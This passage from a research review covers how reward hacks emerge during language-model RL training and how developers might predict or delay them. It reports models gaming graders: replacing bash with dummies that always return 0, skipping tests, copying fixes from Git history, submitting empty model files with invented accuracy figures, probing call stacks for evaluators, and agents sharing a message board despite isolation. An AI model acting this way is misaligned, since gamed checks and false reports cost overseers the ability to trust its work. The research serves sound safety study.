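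GPT-OSS doesn't fit a simple ranking either. It learned hacking readily from EleutherAI's fine-tuning examples but didn't learn it from the UK institute's documents. The examples may do more to raise the first factor because they show the model using a hack, rather than just describing one.

### Hacks that models found without hints

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without synthetic documents. They used existing coding environments, some already hackable, and built others with deliberate flaws. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, helped by a curriculum that encouraged exploration and a mix of environments that changed as the models mastered some of them.

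In one environment, the researchers tried to rule out any single hack that would work on every task. The tests varied from task to task, and the only thing they shared was that each was a command that ended with exit code 0 if the test passed. Both models eventually found a universal hack anyway, replacing the programs that run commands, such as bash, with dummy versions that always return 0. This hadn't become the most common hack by the end of training, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more training.

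On SWE-Fixer, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test, but Kimi never found a hack. Kimi had hacked less often before training, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it. They didn't separate these two possible causes.

The trained models also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, but they often stopped after the first exploit they tried. In a maze task, they could have found the reward function by searching the file system. They rarely searched, but when they did, they exploited it successfully, so the exploit's low base rate came almost entirely from not looking. Yudelson and Ivanov slightly penalized long responses during training, which may partly explain why the models seldom looked around.

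*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a subset of the same environments to train GPT-OSS-20B. Copies of the model that had first gone through "character training", which is meant to give a model stable values, also learned to hack.

### Why the times differ

Where the studies report them, the base rates and onset times are as follows:

| Study | Models | Source of the hack | Hacking before RL | Result of RL | Seeds |
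|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Access to the tests | Many attempts, mostly failed | Takes over after about 25 steps | 5 per model |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Function name in the prompt | 0.09%, with failed attempts | Takes over after 80–100 steps | 3 |
| *Countdown-Code*, RL only | 8 models | Access to the tests | Near 0 for most | 2 of 8 models hack | Not stated |
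| *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuned | The other 6 models | 1.2% cheating examples | Near 0 | Appears within 100 steps, above 80% in two models | Not stated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Synthetic documents | Very low, above 0 | Both Olmo models hack, neither GPT-OSS model does | 2 per model |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | Documents or prompt | Not stated | All four hack within 500 steps | Not stated |
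| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Disguised hints | Not stated | Little or no hacking | Many variations |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Flawed environments | Lower for Kimi | Both hack, but Kimi not on SWE-Fixer | Not stated |

The base rate explains part of the spread. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B rewrote tests constantly and needed 25 steps, while Qwen3-4B started at about one attempt in 1,100 rollouts and needed about 90. Raising the base rate with prompts or cheating examples also leads to hacking. But the effect is much weaker than a search argument would predict. In the experiments that report a base rate, the models should have found a first hack within a few steps, so the difference between 25 and 90 steps is mostly the time training took to amplify the hack after that.

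The difficulty of the honest task matters for amplification, as the capped rewards showed. It could also explain why Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest in *Countdown-Code*, even after seeing examples of cheating, but learned to hack in Hu and colleagues' study. The model could improve at the Countdown puzzles, whereas Hu and colleagues had selected hard competition problems. The two studies also differ in what information the model had about the hacks beforehand, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the difficulty.

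How far a hack transfers from one problem to the next may account for EleutherAI's result. Redefining run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem in the training set, so every success supports the same behavior. With 26 exploit types, a success on one problem may be useless on most others. Suppose that the base rate is 0.09% in both cases and that training adopts a hack after 20 successes. With a universal hack, this takes

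$$\frac{20}{0.0009}\approx 22{,}000$$

rollouts, or 87 steps of 256. If each of 26 hacks works on its own twenty-sixth of the problems and nothing transfers, each hack needs 26 times as many, about 578,000 rollouts or 2,260 steps. The first hit, by contrast, still comes after about 1,100 rollouts, since any of the 26 hacks will do. A run of a few hundred steps would then contain many hacks but show no onset.

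The numbers are only illustrative, because EleutherAI's exploits vary in difficulty and some of what a model learns from one will carry over to others. How much carries over seems to depend on the model and the environment. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, GPT-OSS applied what it had learned to new exploit types without being asked, and Qwen mostly didn't. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with different loopholes and found that learned exploits transfer in "structured but limited ways". Deng and colleagues also found it useful to model how a hack on one programming problem affects others. A model can sometimes create the transfer itself by finding one exploit that defeats many different tests, as with the dummy version of bash.

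### Loopholes that nobody planted

Most of these researchers planted the loophole, and in the experiments with prompts and synthetic documents, they also taught the model about it. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers designed the opportunity to edit the tests, but the cheating examples came from a commercial model that nobody had told to cheat, and the usual filter did not remove them. A developer who trains on another model's successful outputs could unknowingly pass on a hack in the same way.

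The measured times come from conditions fairly favorable to discovery. A planted hack is often short and works on every problem. Researchers who want to study hacking also keep changing the setup until hacking appears. The UK institute used harder problems and larger groups, and EleutherAI continued with GPT-OSS when it couldn't get the Qwen models to hack. Experiments that produced no hacking are probably less likely to be published, so the typical delay may be longer than the published times.

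The runs are also too short to reveal very rare exploits. Two hundred steps of 256 rollouts each produce 51,200 rollouts. At a constant base rate of one in a million, an exploit would appear in only about 5% of such runs, and training would usually have no time to amplify it. A longer production run could find exploits that these experiments missed.

Some unplanted exploits, however, are fairly common. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mix of tasks, describes models that took fixes from a project's Git history, the record of all past changes to its code. On one task, a model displayed the official fix with a standard Git command and copied it. Others found complete copies of the code they were supposed to write in a build folder or a parallel source directory. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same problem as a recurring failure in repair tasks, where agents obtained published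 fixes from outside the intended task. Programmers routinely look through a project's history and files, so such an exploit can have a high base rate even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. It also works in every project where the fix is available, and the alternative, an honest repair, may be hard.

The number of such loopholes varies between benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found a hack for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software repair tasks that its makers had already spent 404 hours fixing. One hack was a table of the 16 tested database queries and their answers, in place of a program that could handle any query. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work on the command line, the audit found hacks for only 2 of 62 tasks, and only when the attacker had read the grader's code. An agent that can't see that code would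 have to guess what the grader checks, which lowers the base rate of an exploit, but not to zero.

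## Finding exploits by reading, reasoning and sharing

An agent guessing a grader's random six-digit code needs about 500,000 attempts on average, but if the code is in a file the agent can open, it can read it in one step. The lower bounds don't cover this case, because their proofs assume that the agent learns about its environment only by acting in it and observing what happens, without knowing in advance what anything means.

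In the bandit proof, an agent can tell the variants apart only by pulling their arms. If it also has an action that displays the number of the good arm, using that action once identifies the variant, and the lower bound on pulls no longer applies. Identifying one code out of a million takes about 20 bits of information. A guess provides about 0.00002 bits on average, while reading a file that contains the code provides all 20.

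The theorems still technically apply when an agent reads a file, because opening the file is an action and its contents are part of the next state. But they are about algorithms that must succeed in every environment of a given size, including those where the file has nothing to do with the reward. A tabular agent has to allow for all of these, because a file name is only a label to it. A language model has learned from pretraining that a file called check_submission.py probably contains the checks. It would do badly in an environment where such names were misleading, but programmers rarely build environments like that.

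### Reading the grader

One task in Thaman's benchmark requires a five-step machine-learning pipeline that ends with a trained model and a report of its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero opened the script that checks submissions and found that it never loads the model. It then submitted an empty model file and a report with plausible made-up numbers, and the submission passed every check.

Thaman's prompts don't mention grading or oversight, so the agents came across the exploits during ordinary work. Simple changes to the environments, such as removing directories the task didn't require, reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. In the log task, o3 had copied the answers meant for the grader, but it solved the problem honestly once the directory containing them was removed.

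Access alone doesn't determine whether a model hacks, though. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, and had the same files and tools in the benchmark, but V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. (These figures match 1 and 25 out of 180, the total of 40 separate tasks and 140 tasks within longer chains.) After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses, while it trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because the two training pipelines differ in more than the presence of RL. RL may have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, or the example responses may have taught V3 to work honestly.

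A model can also find a grader without knowing where it is. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026), language models wrote programs and repeatedly revised them to raise their scores. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and in most setups each new prompt contained earlier programs. In the CloudCast task, the program has to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and its score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars).

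One program by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash searched its own call stack, the list of functions waiting for it to finish, for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score several plans itself and return the best one. To write this, the model only had to assume that something was evaluating its program and guess what a programmer would have named it. A program that can call the evaluator can run many trials inside a single official trial, so the number of official evaluations no longer measures how much it has searched. Legitimate programs scored at most about 0.01 (a cost of about $99), while hacks typically scored above 0.015 (a cost below about $66).

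*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar cases from a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in a language whose software checks every proof. It submitted a file that turned off the decisive check. In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and got the same reward as another agent that solved the task honestly.

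Zheng and colleagues report reward hacking in 69% of the runs they labeled by hand. This isn't the rate at which agents normally hack, because they labeled only 456 of more than 31,000 runs, and the sample includes runs in which someone had deliberately elicited an exploit. If none of the other runs contained a hack, the overall rate would be about 1%. Their finding about timing is more useful here. The exploits typically came in the middle of a run, after some legitimate work. An agent's chance of hacking can therefore rise during an episode as it sees more of its surroundings, and a single rate for the whole episode doesn't show that rise.

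### Hacking without training on the task

Motif's NetHack agent needed long training to reach its exploit, but a pretrained model can sometimes hack *zero-shot*, without any training on the task. Its base rate of hacking is then already high, so the first hack takes only a few episodes on average.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that DeepMind published in 2017. Each puzzle has an *observed reward*, which serves as the proxy, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao told the models which character they controlled and which actions they could take, but not the goal. They ran each model for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

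| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Tomato Watering has the clearest exploit, because stepping on a certain tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward, which is consistent with using this exploit. But the best possible observed reward is about 55, so the model was far from exploiting the tile fully.

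The other results are weaker evidence that models find exploits by reasoning. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, and the supervisor is present in only some episodes. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't taking advantage of its absence. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, even though it had noted this in its reasoning. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended and earned more of both rewards, so going back and forth was a poor strategy even for earning the proxy reward.

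Safe behavior can also be accidental. In another puzzle, the designer doesn't want the agent to avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Some of the failures could have occurred because the models weren't told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which is still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without being told.

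They also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for varied behavior didn't solve the problem. A strong prior speeds up the search for the strategies it favors, but it can delay the discovery of all others, including the honest solution.

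### Turner's argument about rewards an agent has never received

Knowing about an exploit doesn't necessarily make an agent use it. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward doesn't by itself make the agent want reward.

Turner describes an agent that puts trash in a bin and a person who presses a reward button each time it succeeds. The reward strengthens the thinking that led to the success, which was about trash and bins. The agent has never pressed the button itself, so no reward has strengthened a tendency to press it. A more intelligent agent may understand that pressing the button would produce reward, but that knowledge doesn't give it a motive to press it. Turner accepts that an agent could come to care about reward, but something else would have to cause it.

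The policy-gradient formula supports part of this, because it directly strengthens only behavior that appears in the model's own rollouts. How long an exploit takes to first appear therefore depends on how likely the agent is to use it, not on whether the agent understands it. For example, EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen3-32B could find new exploits when asked to but seldom used them otherwise.

However, Turner's argument covers one exploit at a time, and training can strengthen a general habit that leads to many exploits. If a model reasons about what the grader rewards in a fraction z of its rollouts, and then exploits environment i with probability fᵢ, its base rate of exploiting that environment is z · fᵢ, as in the split for EleutherAI's models.

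A success in one environment can raise z, which raises the base rate in every other environment, including those where the model has never used an exploit. For example, if z is one in 10,000 and fᵢ is 0.3 everywhere, each exploit takes about 33,000 rollouts to appear. Once successes elsewhere have raised z to 10%, an exploit in a new environment takes about 33 rollouts to appear.

This is compatible with Turner's premise, because the model has already received rewards for the habit, though not for the new exploit. The habit can also develop without any hacks, because a programmer who asks what the tests check will write code that passes more of them. Honest work can therefore raise z too.

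In the earlier example with 26 separate exploits, a shared habit would cut the rollouts before adoption from 578,000 to about 22,000, the same as if a single exploit worked everywhere.

### Why varied training could favor a general habit

*Physics of RL* derives when a general habit outcompetes narrow tricks that each work in only one environment. In its toy model, every rollout either contains reasoning about the reward or doesn't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves the more the model uses it, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

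With a single environment, reasoning about the reward can win because it starts out more successful or because it improves faster.

Adding environments also helps the habit if it carries over from one to another. A simplified calculation shows how. Let q be the share of rollouts with the habit, q₀ its initial value, g its advantage in success rate and a the learning rate. There are n environments, and a fraction c of every update carries over to each of the others. While q is small, it grows roughly as

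$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx a\,g\,\bigl(1+c(n-1)\bigr)\,q^2 .$$

This is Geodesic's rule for rare actions with an additional factor for transfer. If the habit keeps its advantage for a time T before the narrow tricks catch up, it takes over when

$$1+c(n-1)\;>\;\frac{1}{a\,g\,T\,q_0}.$$

Suppose agT is 100 and c is 0.1. A habit that starts in 1% of rollouts is then at the threshold for taking over with a single environment. A habit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts needs about 91 environments to reach that threshold, and one that starts in 0.01% needs about 991. For rare habits, the required number of environments is almost inversely proportional to the starting frequency, so the relationship is a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

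The toy model's boundary is also close to a straight line on such a plot. In simulations where some environments resembled each other more than others, the habit also became more common as the variety of environments increased, provided that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the narrow skills did.

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its toy model seriously. The toy model unrealistically assumes, for instance, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about the reward. One commenter objected that it ignores the effort needed to learn and use each skill. If the habit only works on top of the narrow skill, it might not be worth learning. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions on small language models with known starting habits.

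Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes these ideas with *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It tests the framework on several training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, even when total compute stays the same. The intuition from the toy model is that adding environments under a fixed budget leaves fewer rollouts for each, so narrow tricks improve more slowly, while a habit that carries over still benefits from all the rollouts.

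This doesn't mean a model must end up seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favor for the same reason, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Well-chosen training prompts might also let a model with the intended motivation score almost as well as one that seeks reward.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

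*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether RL makes real models pay more attention to their graders. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behavior. In one example, a model late in RL training had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

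Such cases are hard to turn into a measurement because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. They trained one copy on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

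$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers comprehensions})-\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers loops}),$$

where the rate is how often the copy writes comprehensions rather than loops. If the first copy does so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points.

The test depends on the conflict between the grader's preference and the users'. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might write more comprehensions because it assumed users wanted them too, or because the documents had made comprehensions more familiar. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with other authorities in place of the users, including a fictional version of OpenAI's leadership and a made-up EU regulation.

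They applied the method to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient in general.

The late model's honesty also depended more on what it believed about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. In another, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. In both tests, the gap in honesty between the two copies was small for the early model and large for the late one.

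To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, built on GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. The gap for the GPT-OSS model was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for the Kimi model, which Redwood also considered the weaker hacker. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a particular authority, and on short Python tasks each showed the largest gap in favor of its own authority.

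The fine-tuning gave no reward for either style, so the late versions of o3 changed their behavior because of information alone. The lower bounds don't account for this, because a model that follows the grader's preferences as soon as it learns about them doesn't need to discover by trial and error what the grader rewards.

But the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a model finds exploits. The documents described what the grader rewarded, whereas in a real environment the model would have to work that out. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

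The trend comes from a single training run and may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect. Both Olmo 3 models had learned to hack in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, so a model can apparently learn specific hacks readily even if ordinary RL hasn't made it more attentive to graders. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for this attentiveness to develop, but the two results alone can't show this.

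Højmark and colleagues mention two related observations by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its environment had exploitable rewards, and this could affect its behavior.

### Sharing the search

When agents can communicate, only one of them has to find an exploit. Suppose 1,200 agents work on similar tasks, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing an exploit that would work for all of them. An isolated agent needs a million attempts on average to find it. With all 1,200 searching, the first discovery comes after about 833 attempts each on average, and if the agents share what they find, the others can use it immediately.

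The lower bounds still hold for the agents as a group, because the group makes a million attempts in total, but they no longer set a minimum number of attempts for each agent. An agent that has just joined may use a rare exploit in its first episode, and a developer who looked only at that agent's history would greatly overestimate how likely it was to find the exploit alone.

Sharing failures helps less. If the agents are looking for a six-digit code and each tries codes in its own random order, they need about 833 attempts each, on average, before one of them finds it. If they divide up the codes so that no guess is repeated, the average falls only by half, to about 417.

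Sharing partial discoveries can help much more. If an exploit requires three separate discoveries, each with a 1% chance per attempt, an agent that has to make all three in one episode succeeds about once in a million episodes. If agents can report each discovery and others can start from there, the group needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. As with the lock with visible positions, this works only if the agents can recognize a partial discovery as progress.

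METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had used a shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An agent that learns this from another agent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

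Developers sometimes build sharing into a system. In many of the setups that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, the prompt includes the best programs found so far. A hack that scores 50% higher than any honest program would rank first, so later programs would likely be based on it, even though no training takes place. Sakarvadia and colleagues filtered out high-scoring CloudCast hacks, so they didn't measure how far such a hack would spread.

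Their results also suggest a drawback of sharing. Programs written one after another, with earlier ones in the prompt, became increasingly similar and were less varied than programs written independently. The best results came from exploring independently at first and then building on the strongest programs. If the same holds for exploits, agents that share everything from the start may concentrate on the first exploit they find and miss better ones.

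### What still takes trials

An agent that has read the grader's code may suspect an exploit, but it still has to find out whether it works. R1-Zero's empty model file passed the script that the agent had read, but Thaman's real grader ran outside the agent's reach and tested the results on hidden data. The agent in the theorem-proving case had also tried to alter the stored build files, but it abandoned the attempt, which added nothing to its reward.

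If one suspicion in five is correct, the agent needs about five attempts on average. It may be able to make several in a single episode if the environment gives feedback during the episode. Otherwise each attempt takes a full episode, but five episodes is still far fewer than a blind search would need. In RL, the exploit also has to earn reward repeatedly before training makes it common, unless the model already uses it because of an established habit of looking for exploits.

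Other exploits come with no clues that an agent could read. Nothing in Prime Intellect's story prompt suggested that the word "Tuesday" would earn a reward. Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain the Qbert bug even after seeing it, and an agent that sees only the screen has no way to predict it.

Graders that are themselves neural networks present a similar problem. Their scoring criteria are spread over millions or billions of parameters, so an agent that could read the parameters would learn little from them. It could guess at common weaknesses, such as high scores for long or flattering answers. But if the grader gives high scores to an odd phrase that no one would think of, the agent has to produce that phrase by chance, and the average wait is again 1/p.

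## Predicting and delaying the discovery of exploits

If an exploit takes 1/p rollouts on average to appear, a developer who knew p could estimate before training when the exploit would appear. In a simplified setting, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that the average time GRPO needs to make a rare rewarded response more likely grows at least in proportion to 1/p. If training also uses successful responses that the model wrote with hints, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

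The hard part is measuring p for a behavior so rare that nobody has seen it yet.

### What clean samples rule out

The simplest method is to draw n rollouts from the model before training and look for hacks. A hack with probability p is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

so n clean rollouts show with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 3/n.

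Training runs can be much larger than any such sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes an RL campaign that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. If all the GPUs ran the whole time, they generated about 14 rollouts per GPU-hour, compared with roughly 2,000 for Deng and colleagues' small models.

| Clean rollouts before training | Highest plausible base rate | Hacks that 100 million rollouts could still contain | GPU-hours of sampling, at 14 rollouts per hour |
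|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 700 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 | 71,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 | 7.1 million |

To be 95% confident that such a campaign has at most a 5% chance of containing even one hack, the developer would need 6 billion clean rollouts, 60 times as many as the campaign itself. A few isolated hacks may not matter, though. In the puzzle world, a run expected to produce 10 successful groups had only a 10% chance of take-off. If the same were true of hacks, 30 million clean rollouts would be enough to limit the chance of take-off to 10%, which is still almost a third as many as in the campaign.

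These figures treat the campaign as one environment, but Beam's training covered many kinds of task. An exploit that works in only 1% of the 100 million rollouts gets about a million chances to be discovered. However, training on other tasks can raise p before the first hack appears and so make discovery faster. A sample that appears free of hacks may also contain some that the developer failed to recognize.

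### Extrapolating to rarer behavior

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem *low probability estimation* and compare two approaches to it on small language models. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than random sampling would. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores for each possible output and estimates the rare output's probability from the distribution's tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

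*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each event is a single output token, not a whole program.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They estimate how likely each prompt in a small test set is to produce an unwanted behavior, and use the ten highest probabilities to predict how high the probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

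$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where C and α come from the fit. For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further factor of ten in n multiplies it by 2/3. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then produce the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low.

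This method could work for reward hacks, because when a model first finds a hack depends mostly on the prompts where the hack is most likely. However, Jones and colleagues tested finished models, not models in training. In most experiments, they also computed the probability of a specific known answer from the model's token probabilities, which a developer can't do for a hack nobody has thought of. If one environment has an unusually easy loophole, the trend across the others won't reveal it.

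### Reasoning prefixes from a donor model

EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacks. The researchers assumed that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before using it, so they gave the model the start of such reasoning and let it continue.

To get natural-sounding beginnings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model, the *donor*, on exploits without any reasoning. When the donor then solved problems with reasoning, it often reasoned its way to an exploit in a style close to the original model's. The researchers gave the first few words of this reasoning to the original model as a prefix and checked whether its completion contained an exploit. For a single problem, the estimated hacking rate is

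$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where yᵢ is the i-th prefix, Eᵢ is 1 if the completion contains an exploit and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the donor write that prefix. If the donor writes a prefix once in 100 samples and the original model once in 10 million, an exploit after that prefix counts as only 1/100,000 of an exploit.

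EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on other types of exploit, and compared the estimates with the rates it found by plain sampling:

| Training step | Estimated hacking rate | Rate from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates were still noisy because a few prefixes with large weights can dominate the sum, and one estimate was an impossible 110%.

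The early estimates failed because the assumption about reasoning was wrong. At step 15, 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 by step 44. Most early hacks therefore looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce exploitative code. The donor's prefixes missed them, and the earlier split of the base rate into looking for an exploit and finding one also leaves them out.

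A developer who relied on the estimate at step 1 would expect about 0.3 hacks in 100 million rollouts, but the measured rate implies 29,000. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't certify a run as safe.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first two or three checkpoints which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. Ranking the types by how fast their estimates rose correctly separated all 6 that did from the 10 that didn't. Prefixes written by Claude did no better than chance. But 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly measured whether the method could distinguish models trained on exploits from models that weren't. Predicting which exploits will emerge within one RL run is harder, and EleutherAI hasn't tested that.

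### Warning signs before onset

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks at what the model can explain for warning signs of an exploit. It defines PRIME (unrelated to the company Prime Intellect) as the ability to judge whether a solution really works, predict whether the proxy grader will accept it, and identify how to exploit the difference.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three ways to cheat. At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed collection of solutions and asked it about each part of the ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers earned at least 4.

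The model learned to judge correctness around step 27, to predict the grader's verdict around step 47, and to explain exploits around step 103. The PRIME score passed 0.35 around step 124, and the model hacked in more than a quarter of rollouts consistently from about step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts, the hacking rate 20 steps later was about 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

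The score warns of onset but not of the first hit. In one example, at step 40, the model submitted an object that compares as equal to everything and described it as a legitimate solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The share of the model's reasoning about known hacks that called them correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits often look accidental.

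A developer can measure PRIME only after training has begun, and needs examples of hacks to ask about. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead may not hold for other models or loopholes.

In the same experiments, hacking returned faster after an interruption than it had first emerged. At step 180, when the model hacked 40% of the time, the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to a quarter of rollouts within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model used the remaining one in 49% to 61% of rollouts within 60 steps, depending on which loophole was left.

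### Simulating a run in advance

SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, predicts before a training run begins when the model will start reward hacking. Its data come from 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, with 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. The models could exploit two loopholes. One let the model define its own test function, and the other rewarded programs that passed only the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers.

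Onset is the point at which 50% of rollouts count as hacks. For the test-function loophole, these include failed attempts, as well as correct solutions with a test function that is too lenient, so onset can come before half of the rollouts earn reward by cheating.

The initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine when hacking begins. Runs that started from the same model varied widely in onset when Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts.

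SimHack doesn't simulate the neural network. For each prompt, it tracks only the shares of correct, hacking and other rollouts. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts from these shares for the prompts in the batch and compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does. The results then change the shares on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the rule is

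$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t+b_t),\qquad S_{i,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Z_{i,0}+\Delta_{i,t},\;0\bigr).$$

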